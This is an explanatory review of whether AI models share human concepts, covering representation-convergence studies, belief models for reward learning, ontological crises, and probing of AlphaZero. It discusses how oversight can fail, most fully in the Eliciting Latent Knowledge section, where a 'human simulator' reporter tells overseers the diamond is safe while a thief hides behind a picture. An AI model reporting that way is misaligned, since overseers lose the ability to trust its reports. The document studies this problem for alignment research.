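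An invented model with 1,000 features shows why length matters. If the overseer's concept is one of those features, ten well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to identify it, since each answer can halve the number of candidates. If her concept combines 20 of the features, she needs at least 138 answers to identify which 20, and more to set their weights. When the concept is a single feature, corrections only have to identify something the model already has. A few ordinary ones could do that, as they did for the robot that already counted its time steps over the laptop.

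Wentworth gives Yudkowsky a 10 to 20 percent chance of being right about this, and writes that if he were sure Yudkowsky was right, a 99 percent probability of doom would seem reasonable to him. Yudkowsky replied that he expects models' concepts to match human ones most closely for things like electrons, and much less closely for human values.

### What comparisons between networks have found

Researchers can check whether existing networks come to resemble one another, though nobody can yet compare a superhuman AI's concepts with a person's. In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence that convergence is largely the default.

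Huh and colleagues showed photographs to vision models and captions of the same photographs to language models. For each photograph, they found the ten other photographs nearest to it in the vision model's representation, and the ten other captions nearest to its caption in the language model's. They measured overlap as the fraction of these neighbors that came from the same photograph-caption pairs, so three matches out of ten give an overlap of 0.3. With the 1,024 pairs they used, chance would give about 0.01. The overlap was higher for more capable language models.

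Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the test on 204 pairs of vision and language models and found that part of the trend came from how researchers measure similarity. Scores that compare the whole arrangement of points, instead of just the nearest neighbours, rise when representations have more dimensions, even if the two models have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances to score well by luck.

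To remove both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one model's inputs so that captions no longer matched photographs, and recomputed the best score many times. Their calibrated score counts only the part of the raw score above a threshold that scores from shuffled inputs rarely exceed. If the raw score is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, the calibrated score is (0.5 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.17. They then checked how closely each measure tracked the language models' capability.

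| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) | Overall pattern of similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall shape | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | Which ten items are nearest | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

They conclude that networks are converging on which things they represent as near each other, but not on how far apart they represent them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You et al., 2026) also distinguishes convergence in relations from convergence in distances.

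The newest study, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), shows that the correction can itself remove a trend. The best score among shuffled layers grows with the effective dimension of the representations, so subtracting it penalises some models more than others. On Meta's LLaMA-1 language models, calibration changed the measured trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the calibrated trend kept its sign. They consider it an open question whether the overall arrangement converges.

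Agreement about neighbours also depends on how fine the comparison is. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke et al., 2026) searched collections of up to 15 million items instead of about a thousand. In the larger collections, the vision model and the language model each found a better match for a given item, but often not the same one. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this drop in agreement to scale. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about the closest 1 percent, whereas ten out of a million are the closest 0.001 percent. When they let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, the overlap stayed nearly stable. The models therefore agree fairly well at a coarse scale and less well at a fine one. For example, they might both place a wine glass near other glassware but disagree about which glasses are most alike. An overseer's corrections will often concern distinctions at that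 finer scale.

Similarity scores can also be high without any learning. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. In a control test, networks with random weights had a CKA similarity of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained networks. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related philosophical objection that such scores measure shared structure, so without some account of what fixes a representation's content, a spurious correlation can pass for a shared concept. A feature that responds to every glass in a set of photographs may represent glass or shininess, and two networks can share it in either case. The paper suggests studying representations through the tasks they serve.

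Networks may resemble one another because they learn from the same human photographs and writing. That would weaken the claim that every possible mind converges on the same concepts. An overseer could accept this, because she only needs the model she oversees to have her concepts, and human data is a good source of them. A model that learned mostly from other sources, such as its own experiments, might lack them.

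### Concepts a richer model can reconstruct

A model can be useful to an overseer even if none of its features matches hers. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) works out when a richer set of features can substitute for a person's own.

They define a person's *ontology* as a function that takes any course of events and returns a list of feature strengths, such as how scary a story is and how strongly it moralises. The person values the events by a weighted sum of those strengths, as in ordinary reward learning, but her ratings depend on the strengths she *believes* are present. In an early experiment they cite, people watching a video of a simulated robot hand sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, and rewarded it for the wrong behaviour. A learner with access to the viewers' beliefs could have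 attributed the reward to grasping.

A *belief model* combines the person's features, her ontology, her beliefs about what she observes, and any known limits on her weights. It is *complete* if her ratings determine how she would value every course of events. In one example, an evaluator rates several pieces of code and overlooks the only security hole. A reward that favours security holes then fits her ratings as well as the correct one does. If the learner knows that she missed the hole, adding a piece of code whose hole she notices makes the model complete, even though she still misses the first one. She has the concept of a security hole and only fails to spot one, so this is not the reverse case.

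Nobody can write down a real person's belief model, so Lang and Forré ask when another model can replace it. One belief model *covers* the person's if, for any weights she might have, some weights in the covering model produce the same ratings and the same true values. If the covering model is also complete, any weights in it that fit all her ratings will give every course of events the same value she would.

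#### When the person's feature is a sum

Suppose a robot counts the time steps its cup spends over a laptop and over a phone. The person thinks only in terms of "electronics", so her single feature is the sum of the two counts. She takes off 2 points for each of those steps.

| Path | Steps over laptop | Steps over phone | Steps over electronics | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 | −6 |
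| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | −6 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 7 | −14 |

The robot doesn't need an "electronics" feature, because taking off 2 points for each step over electronics is the same as taking off 2 for each step over the laptop or the phone. If w₁ and w₂ are the robot's weights, her rating of path A gives 3w₁ = −6, and her rating of path B gives w₁ + 2w₂ = −6, so both weights are −2. The robot, which has no "electronics" feature, then correctly predicts −14 for path C, which she has not rated.

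The general argument is the same. Write the person's features as λ, her weights as R and the model's features as λ̂. If some linear map Ψ turns the model's features into hers, then

her value = R · λ = R · (Ψλ̂) = (ΨᵀR) · λ̂

so ΨᵀR, a set of weights on the model's own features, reproduces her values exactly. Nobody has to know Ψ, because the learner can find suitable weights by fitting her ratings.

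The same map also has to translate beliefs. Suppose a coffee pot hides the phone from her on path B. She sees one step over electronics and gives −2. If the robot treats this as a rating of what really happened, it solves w₁ + 2w₂ = −2 and concludes that phones don't matter. If it instead represents what she saw, one step over the laptop and none over the phone, her rating agrees with w₁ = −2. The phone's weight remains unknown until she rates a path where she can see it.

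Extra features also require extra feedback. Someone who knew that the person thinks in terms of electronics could work out her weight from path A alone. The robot also needs path B, because path A alone leaves its weight for the phone undetermined. If a large network's activations vary in 4,096 independent directions and nothing else is known about the person's weights, the method guarantees the right answer only when her ratings cover at least 4,096 independent situations. Prior knowledge reduces this number. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a robot hand has to press a button on a small square grid, and the person sees it only from below. Her ratings determine the reward once the learner assumes that she doesn't care which way round the scene is.

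#### When the features cannot express it

Now suppose the person minds only when the cup is full, and the robot still counts only steps over each device. On each of two trips, the cup spends two steps over the laptop and one over the phone, but it is full on the first trip and empty on the second. She rates the first trip −6 and the second 0. Any formula that uses only the two counts gives both trips the same score, so the best the robot can do is predict −3 for each and be wrong by 3 both times. Her feedback was enough to select the right weights when she cared about electronics, but for the robot to learn a preference about full cups, someone has to add a feature that tracks whether the cup is full.

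The robot also cannot represent products of features, even though it has both counts. If the person minds only trips that cross both devices, she rates a trip over either device alone 0. Those ratings force both weights to zero, so a trip over both also scores zero.

#### Large models as the richer set

Lang and Forré propose using the internal activations of a large pretrained model as the covering features. They point to evidence that linear maps can extract many human concepts from such activations. The learner would use the person's ratings to fit weights on those activations, then apply the same weights to the full course of events, including parts she did not see.

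They call matching the person's beliefs the most speculative part of the proposal. When she only lacks some information, the model could read just what she saw. Otherwise, they suggest telling it to "Think about the following input like a typical human evaluator", or using an earlier, less capable version of the model that might have the same blind spots. They note that a prompt may change what a model writes without changing its internal representation. They also assume that the model is capable enough for an exact linear translation to exist. If the person cares whether a mathematical proof is correct, for example, the activations have to track correctness even where she cannot check it. They call the proposal preliminary and leave testing it to future work.

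### One concept in one model

An overseer cannot learn from the network comparisons whether her model has the particular concept she needs, so someone has to test for that concept directly. If ten of 1,024 photographs show fragile objects, two models could disagree completely about the neighbours of those ten, agree perfectly about the other 1,014, and still have an average overlap of 0.99. The correlations in Gröger and colleagues' study are even less useful for this purpose. A correlation of 0.85 means that overlap rises steadily with capability, and it would be just as high if the overlap itself were small.

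A model may represent a concept without acting on it. Usama and Chang trained a probe on one language model's activations to predict whether that model would answer a question correctly. When they applied the probe to other models, it was right 66 percent of the time, compared with 62.9 percent for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe relied on changed only 1.5 to 5.5 percent of the models' answers. They conclude that the models share information about correctness without using it. This evidence is weak, because a probe that beats guessing by about 3 points has found very little information to remove. Skirzyński and colleagues' tests with cartoon robots provide a clearer example: one model encoded the shape of unfamiliar feet but made little use of it.

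Usama and Chang's other results also suggest that similar representations need not lead to similar behaviour. Across 14 of the models, average representational similarity (CKA) was 0.897 on questions that at most four of them answered correctly, and 0.830 on questions that at least ten did. Mathematics problems showed the opposite pattern. Pairs of models also had more similar representations on questions where they gave different answers (0.951) than on questions where they gave the same answer (0.906).

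A commenter on Wentworth's post raises the same problem for goals. The commenter argues that an AI that predicts people well will represent human values, because treating people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict them. The commenter sees little reason for the AI's own values to be related to those representations in a way people would like, but thinks the representations would make alignment research easier.

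Yudkowsky doubts that machine learning can reliably point an AI in any direction its builders choose, even when a short enough translation exists, and suspects that this accounts for most of the disagreement. Wentworth replies that he doesn't expect ordinary training to achieve this either. He has more hope for other techniques, such as finding the part of a model that searches for plans and changing what it searches for.

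## The case that models will divide the world differently from people

The argument on Yudkowsky's side predates large language models and began with goals that programmers write by hand. A programmer writes a goal in one set of concepts, the AI later adopts a better model of the world, and the new model no longer contains the goal's concepts. An *ontology* is the set of concepts that a person or model uses to describe the world, and an *ontology mismatch* is a difference between two ontologies that makes translation between them hard or impossible.

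*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on how atoms move. If the agent switches to quantum mechanics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new ontology may not include them. The agent then has to reinterpret its goal before it can plan, a problem de Blanc calls an *ontological crisis*.

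The agent would avoid the crisis if its goal referred only to its own sensor readings, since those stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers want changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate.

### A corridor that turns out to be longer

De Blanc's own method translates the goal through a map between the two models. Each model has a finite list of states, rules for how each action moves the agent between states, and the sensor readings to expect in each state. The map, φ, takes a state in the new model and gives a probability for each state in the old one. The value of a new state is then

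value of new state = sum over old states of (probability under φ × value of old state)

To find φ, a program also looks for a second map, from the old model to the new one. It scores the pair by how well each model can stand in for the other. For example, it takes a state in the new model, translates it into the old one, applies the old rule for "move right", translates the result back, and compares that with what the new model predicts directly. It also compares the sensor readings. The score is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences from all these comparisons in both directions, and the program adjusts the maps to make it small.

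De Blanc tried this on an agent that models its world as a corridor with four locations and has the goal of standing at the right end. It can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five locations. The table gives the best map from ten runs, and its last column adds an invented goal, to be in the left half of the old corridor.

| New location | Old location it maps to | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the left half |
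|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over as most people would expect. The invented goal is less clear, because the old corridor had no middle location. A programmer who wanted the agent in the left half might have counted the middle as inside or outside that half. Neither model contains the information needed to tell which, but the method still gives the middle half the value.

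The map also cannot recover a distinction that the new model lacks. If one new state covers what used to be two, φ translates it into a single mixture of both, and a goal that gave one of them a higher value can no longer distinguish them. The programmer's concept is then missing from the new model, just as "fragile" was missing from the warehouse model.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. He leaves open how to handle continuous models, new sensors and time steps of different lengths. He also suggests finding out how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes. The corridor may be an easy case, since only its level of detail changes. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016) argues that researchers have treated a range of problems of varying difficulty as a single problem, and it puts changes in granularity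 in their own category.

### Diamonds in the wrong universe

In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) posed the problem using a goal that seems easy to define, turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond consists of carbon atoms, each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The hypothetical AI has unlimited computing power. These assumptions remove some difficulties of alignment but leave many others, including how to connect the goal to the AI's model of the world.

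Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* imagines programmers who know about atoms but not what atoms are made of. They build an AI that considers every possible universe of indivisible atoms, and they write a rule that counts carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. The rule works in every universe the AI can consider, but the real universe is not one of them, because real atoms have parts and obey quantum mechanics.

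When the AI sees the results of quantum experiments, it looks for the simplest universe made of indivisible atoms that would produce them. That universe contains an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the AI's webcam. The AI then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary universe outside the computer, and it is unclear what it would do to the real one.

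A test of fit would not detect the problem with the diamond AI. The AI's hypothesis predicts its webcam input well, even though its goal no longer refers to anything real. By contrast, the robot that misread a push away from a laptop had hypotheses that predicted the person's behaviour badly, so a measure such as situational confidence could reveal that something was missing.

Common sense suggests that the AI should treat any nucleus with six protons as a carbon atom and go on making ordinary diamonds. Arbital calls this *utility rebinding* and says that nobody has a formula for it. Even this leaves choices open, because the original goal did not settle whether to count carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Arbital compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone who has only ever valued whole human minds must decide what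 to value once she learns that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of them.

An AI would face the same problem much earlier, without any change in physics, if it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds. It could ask its programmers what they meant, but if its definition of "programmer" also refers to atoms, it may not be able to find them.

One research direction Arbital suggests is to restrict the AI to hypotheses written in a language people can search. The AI would still learn its own model, but its creators could search the model's categories for one that matches a description of carbon, and repeat the search after each change.

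A commenter on the article thinks the problem comes mostly from writing the goal by hand. If an AI learned what a programmer is from its observations, the commenter argues, the same learning process could work out what a programmer is when the AI adopts a new theory of physics. This is a good reply for modern systems, whose developers don't define "programmer" in terms of atoms. But an AI that learns concepts from observations may learn to track the observations instead of their causes, so that its concept of a diamond picks out pictures of diamonds. Later work centered on whether training can prevent this.

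### Concepts that depend on the thinker

In a 2024 comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth's account of their disagreement about natural abstractions, Yudkowsky expects models to share some kinds of human concepts more than others. He expects noticeable agreement on concepts used only to predict the natural world, such as "electron".

He expects less agreement on concepts about actions and *affordances*, meaning what a situation allows someone to do. For example, a robot that lifts things by suction could easily pick up a smooth plate but not a sponge, while a person can easily pick up both.

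Yudkowsky expects AIs and people to agree least on what he calls *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on how the mind using them works. His example is "easy to understand". Whether something is easy depends on the mind trying to understand it, and an AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort. It might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them, or only by whether it can predict them at all. He adds that this concept may be general enough for an AI to have a matching one anyway.

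People often overlook this dependence, he writes, because they mistake the boundary for a feature of the world. Two observers who agree on every fact about a mathematical proof can still disagree about whether it is easy to understand, because they have different minds, but they are much less likely to disagree about whether something is an apple. It is not always clear whether a concept is reflective. One commenter offers "marriage" as a concept that is not, and another replies that after an annulment a Catholic priest might say a couple was never married, while someone else would say they were.

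Yudkowsky puts human values and corrigibility in the reflective group. A commenter gives two reasons for including values. Much of what people want concerns their own states, such as being happy or free of pain, and they also want some control over their own futures. By contrast, if a robot only wants less blue in the universe, its goal depends on its own workings only if the robot itself is blue. Yudkowsky's comment does not explain why corrigibility belongs in the group, but a plausible reason is that a corrigible AI has to keep its overseers able to correct it, which depends on what they can understand, what they would notice and what they would count as interference.

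If he is right, an AI is least likely to share the concepts that would do most to make it safe. Two objections appear in the replies.

The first argument is that an AI that predicts people has to model whatever their behaviour depends on, including their reflective concepts. A commenter compares this with predicting the mistakes students will make on a mathematics problem, which is easier for someone who knows the right answer. Similarly, a model can more easily predict how someone will explain what she would value if she thought harder when it represents where her thinking is heading. Another commenter says that an observer could learn what an alien species finds easy to understand without finding the same things easy.

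A system that reads and writes human text benefits from representing what is easy for people to understand. This is a strong reply to the claim that models will lack such concepts. But a model can represent the concept as a fact about people without using it to sort its own plans, and an overseer's correction needs to affect those plans.

The second objection is that human concepts also differ from person to person. If different brains produce different meanings for "be helpful", giving orders to another person should carry the same danger, at least when that person is much more powerful. Other commenters answer that people share a brain design, while an AI has a different design and different sensors and limbs. The objector accepts that an AI differs more, but asks how much difference is too much. Yudkowsky's classification ranks concepts by risk but doesn't give a threshold.

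Neither objection answers Yudkowsky's separate doubt that training can reliably make an AI pursue what its builders intend. He thinks this doubt matters more. A report from the Alignment Research Center describes in detail how training could fail to find a translation even when one exists.

### Two reporters with the same training score

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a vault that protects a diamond. An AI controls the vault's machinery using a *predictor*, a model that takes the current camera feed and a possible series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera while a thief takes the real one.

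To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to somehow represent the picture and the theft. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to attach a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People can train the reporter only on cases where they are confident of the answer.

In their main test case, the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by arrows that show which depend on which. The person has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's pack". The predictor may instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. It would then have no single variable for the diamond's location, but a program could still compute the location by going through the points, finding the diamond and naming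 the place.

A reporter that does this is a *direct translator*. Christiano and colleagues worry that the reporter could instead be a *human simulator*, which uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person would conclude from them. The table gives both reporters' answers to "Is the diamond in the room?" in three invented cases.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people check it? |
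|---|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm scares the thief away | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in plain view | Empty stand | No | No | Yes |
| The thief hides behind a perfect picture and takes the diamond | Diamond | No | Yes | No |

Training uses only the first two kinds of case, where the reporters agree, so no number of such examples would distinguish the human simulator from the direct translator. If people sometimes make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because only the simulator reproduces those mistakes.

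In the robot examples, a missing concept led the learner to an explanation that fitted the person's feedback poorly, such as a preference for height. The human simulator, by contrast, fits the feedback at least as well as the intended reporter does. This worry remains even if an AI has to model people's concepts in order to predict them, because a model that better predicts what people would say also has more information to use in simulating them.

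Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that translation is a more natural solution for training to reach than the human simulator, but they want a method that would work even in the worst case. They reject a method if they can find one plausible situation in which it fails. Their report therefore establishes that training could produce the human simulator, but not how often it would.

### Looking for data that would separate them

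Having someone who knows the truth provide the labels would be an improvement, but it would not rule out every model that simulates a human observer. A trusted person could operate the vault, deliberately trick the camera and record what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that people could think of. If the operator exploits number 9 and an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90, the observer finds nothing wrong, and a simulator of that observer gets the answer wrong in training. A simulator of a more careful person, who checks all one hundred, gets it right, but it would still fail if the AI later used a fact about transistors that no person knows.

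That fact about transistors belongs to the reverse case, because the model has a distinction that the overseer lacks. Other AI systems might teach people what they are missing, but Christiano and colleagues reply that any process of explaining knowledge to people may take more resources than training a network to acquire it. For example, a system that predicts how proteins fold may take far fewer resources to train than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

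In a more speculative proposal, people would adopt whatever model of the world predicts best and answer questions in its terms. The original problem would remain, because the best model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber. People could then predict the video very well but still be unable to use those predictions to label what is in the room.

Christiano and colleagues describe several ways an AI's concepts could differ from people's. An AI might think in terms of particles where people think in terms of solid objects, though they think such a clean difference in physics is unlikely. It might predict society using principles that don't refer to what individual people believe. They worry most about messy differences that can't be described as a higher or lower level of detail. This seemed possible to them because parts of the computation in language models at the time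 looked so unfamiliar.

### Penalising the wrong reporter

Penalising complexity during training might separate the two reporters even if data cannot. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, so the penalty should favour the translator. But the length of those definitions depends on the predictor. If simulating a person takes a million lines of code and translating takes 10,000, the penalty strongly favours the translator. With a larger and stranger predictor, the translator might need two million lines, and the same penalty would favour the simulator. A commenter on *Implications of automated ontology identification* likewise argues that a strong demand for simplicity can rule out the direct translator.

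Another proposal is to penalize reporters that wait for the predictor to finish the video. A direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond, while a simulator needs to know what the camera will show. Christiano and colleagues give the counterexample of a thief who first tampers with the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the tampering is complete, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but the theft has not been decided, so a simulator can answer earlier than a direct translator.

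Penalties on computing time are more promising. A translator can reuse the predictor's hard reasoning, while a simulator has to redo some of it in human terms. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some set of training questions is hard enough to make honesty the fastest strategy. They also could not rule out consistency checks across many scenarios, which might catch a reporter that mentions tampering only when people could see it. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50 percent.

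### Chairs and miasma

Two of the report's examples show how a model could lack an overseer's concept and still give her the answer she needs.

The first is a version of the ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced. An AI describes the world as physical fields that constantly change. Its overseer thinks of solid objects that persist, and asks whether this is the chair she was sitting on a minute ago. The AI's description contains no object that stays the same over that minute, but the AI should say yes. "Same chair" is how she explains why the chair looks the same at both times, and the AI's description of the fields contains a matching process, in which nothing much happened to the chair.

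Now suppose someone removed the chair at 7:05 and put an identical one in its place. The chair looks the same because someone chose a good copy, and telling the overseer that nothing had happened would be plainly wrong. If someone instead replaced the chair one small piece at a time, people could argue about whether it was the same chair, but saying that nothing had happened would still be wrong. The AI has to distinguish the histories that the overseer would distinguish, but it doesn't have to settle whether the chair is the same one.

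In the second example, the overseer believes that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, and the AI has a model of viruses. Ten people fall ill after a party. If miasma is the only way the overseer can explain such a cluster, Christiano and colleagues want the AI to say that miasma was present, because the pattern she uses the word to explain has a real cause, the virus. If a poisoner had made the same ten people ill, she might again infer miasma, but the AI should say that there was none.

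A human simulator would say "miasma" both times, because it reports what she would believe. A direct translator would separate the two cases using a distinction she has, between bad air and other causes, even though her theory of bad air is false. The AI also has the concept of a virus, which she lacks, but it can answer her question without teaching it to her.

Christiano and colleagues say they would not accept a wrong answer about miasma as proof that a method had failed, because the human theory is too vague to make the right answer clear. That makes the chair the better test. Both examples assume that the model's description of the world distinguishes between the relevant histories. If no variable in that description differs between the original chair and the copy, no translation, linear or otherwise, can recover the difference.

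### Questions with clear answers

Christiano and colleagues limit their aim to *narrow elicitation*. The reporter has to answer a question only if it already means something to the person and the right answer would be clear to anyone who understood what was happening. It does not have to resolve borderline cases or explain new ideas.

They illustrate the limit with a man called Bob who has tiny machines in his brain. When asked for a random number, he says seven. People have no explanation for that beyond chance, so the reporter may answer "chance" even if the machines influenced him. When asked for the capital of France, he says Paris. People would explain that by saying he learned it and remembers it. But if a machine has replaced that part of his brain and produces the word, it is plainly wrong to say that he answered from memory.

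They think narrow answers may be enough for safety because people don't need to judge the whole future at once. Someone can judge whether tomorrow's version of herself is safe, well and still thinking for herself, and leave harder questions to that future self, who can do the same. An AI would choose actions by predicting what the last person in this chain would approve of. If it becomes unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

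The plan assumes that an AI can keep people safe while it gains influence on their behalf, and that a long series of small judgements will not gradually lead to a bad outcome. Christiano and colleagues accept the risk of that outcome because people already take it when they make choices that affect who they will become.

Narrow questions also avoid some of Yudkowsky's concern. The question "Is the diamond in the room?" is about the physical world, where he expects models' concepts to match people's most closely. Whether people are happy or thinking freely is less clearly a question about the physical world.

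Narrow elicitation helps less with everyday corrections. An overseer who says that a cup is "too close to the laptop" is often correcting a borderline case, and no fact about the scene determines where her boundary lies. Sometimes she can replace the question with a clearer one. Christiano and colleagues discuss an AI that assembles something like a strawberry from scratch. Because it may be unclear which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, they suggest asking whether it came from a strawberry plant, and whether that plant grew from the seed of another. This works because a strawberry's history is a good substitute for its definition, but "too close" has no history that she could ask about instead.

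### Learning from human text

Much of this argument concerns AIs that form their concepts with little human guidance, but language models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that this plausibly gives them many human-like representations early on. They have to learn what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness" before they are trained to be honest and helpful.

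Carlsmith contrasts AI training with evolution, which Yudkowsky often compares it to. Natural selection rewarded humans for passing on their genes, but it could not have given them that as a conscious goal, because for most of history nobody had the concept. AI training can reward a model for honesty after the model has learned the concept. Carlsmith accepts that a model can understand honesty without caring about it, but he thinks early understanding makes the concept more likely to shape what the model pursues.

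Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply to this argument in *If AIs are trained on human data*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that human data makes AIs more likely to care about human concepts, "but this doesn't help much." They compare this to monkeys at typewriters, which are far more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet*, with the typing errors corrected, than all of Shakespeare, but will still fail. Elsewhere in the supplement, they distinguish the machinery needed to be one person from the machinery needed to predict many people.

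The comparison with monkeys assumes that the target is extremely small, and Carlsmith disputes this for the AIs he wants people to build. He agrees that an AI that reshapes the whole future around slightly wrong values would leave almost nothing that people care about. An AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power can tolerate more error, because its concepts only need to produce safe behaviour in the situations it meets. He points out that image classifiers can be reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes on doctored pictures that would not fool a person.

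Carlsmith also notes that when AI models had misbehaved, they had mostly done so for reasons people could recognise, such as completing a task or following a principle too far. When he wrote his essay, he knew of no especially worrying case in which a model had gone rogue in pursuit of a truly alien goal. Such cases are better evidence about motives than about concepts, and he still thinks it quite plausible that the motives of current models would look strange to anyone who fully understood them.

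Both sides therefore accept that human text brings models closer to human concepts, but they disagree about how close the concepts need to be. Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic when he wrote the essay, still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to restrain AIs smarter than people. He grants that the stranger a model's motives are, the harder it is for people to predict how those motives will apply in a new case. An overseer can usually guess what another person will count as honest by asking what she would count as honest herself. If a model's concept only resembles hers, that guess is least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where she has not had a chance to correct it.

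## Which human concepts probes have found in trained networks

Researchers can test part of this dispute by checking whether a trained network represents a particular human concept, usually with a probe trained on the network's internal activations. Probing works best when a program can compute the right answer for every input, so the clearest results come from board games and simulated planets. Truth, harm and deception matter more to an overseer, but they are harder to label and the results are less consistent.

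### How researchers train and score a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chess network represents being in check. She collects many positions, and a program labels each one. She runs the network on every position and records the activations at one layer, a list of numbers z. Without changing the network, she then looks for weights w and a constant b that bring

estimate = w · z + b

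as close as possible to the labels. Finally, she scores the probe on positions it has not seen.

This probe is *linear* because its estimate is a weighted sum. Researchers prefer simple probes because a powerful one could learn to compute the concept from information the network merely passes along. Many also add a penalty on the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero.

For a concept with a numerical value, the usual score is

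r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

If the true values are 0, 2 and 4 and the probe estimates 1, 2 and 3, the squared errors add up to 2 and the squared distances from the average add up to 8, so r² is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. A probe that always outputs the average has an r² of 0. For yes-or-no concepts, many papers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe gives a random "yes" case a higher score than a random "no" case. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a probe that scores every "no" case above every "yes" case has an AUROC of 0.

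These scores need baselines. A chess position already determines whether the king is in check, so the network can only make that information easier to read. Researchers therefore train the same kind of probe on the raw input and on a network with random weights, and check whether the probe on the trained network scores higher than both.

Even a large improvement leaves two doubts, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. The probe may track something that only correlates with the concept, as a word's frequency correlates with its part of speech. And the rest of the network may never use the information the probe reads. To test whether it does, researchers *steer* the network by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations, then check whether the output changes as expected for that concept.

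### Human concepts in a self-taught chess network

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so it cannot have copied concepts from human players. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched the network for human chess concepts at every layer and at many points during training.

Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers wrote formulas for ideas such as king safety, threats and mobility. The researchers programmed another 116 themselves, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. They trained each probe for a numerical concept on 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on another 30,000.

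In AlphaZero, many concepts were hard for probes to read until about 32,000 steps into a million-step training run, and then rapidly became easier. The longer preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), reports that probes predicted Stockfish's overall score of a position with an r² above 0.75 from the tenth of the network's 20 main layers onwards. Probes could also read whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network computes at least one move ahead without search.

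Some concepts scored poorly everywhere, including the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a player's bishop, and a few others stayed near zero. Concepts about pawns were over-represented among the failures. The network may not represent them, but McGrath and colleagues suggest that the probes may have missed them. A board usually has more pawns than any other kind of piece, so a probe may need many non-zero weights to track them, which the sparsity penalty discourages.

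In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's overall score was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a half-finished exchange because the engine's search will follow the exchange to its end. AlphaZero's search runs to a fixed depth, so its network's evaluation has to account for more of what comes next. The two evaluations agree on most boards but differ during exchanges like these, where an overseer who assumed they were the same would misread the network.

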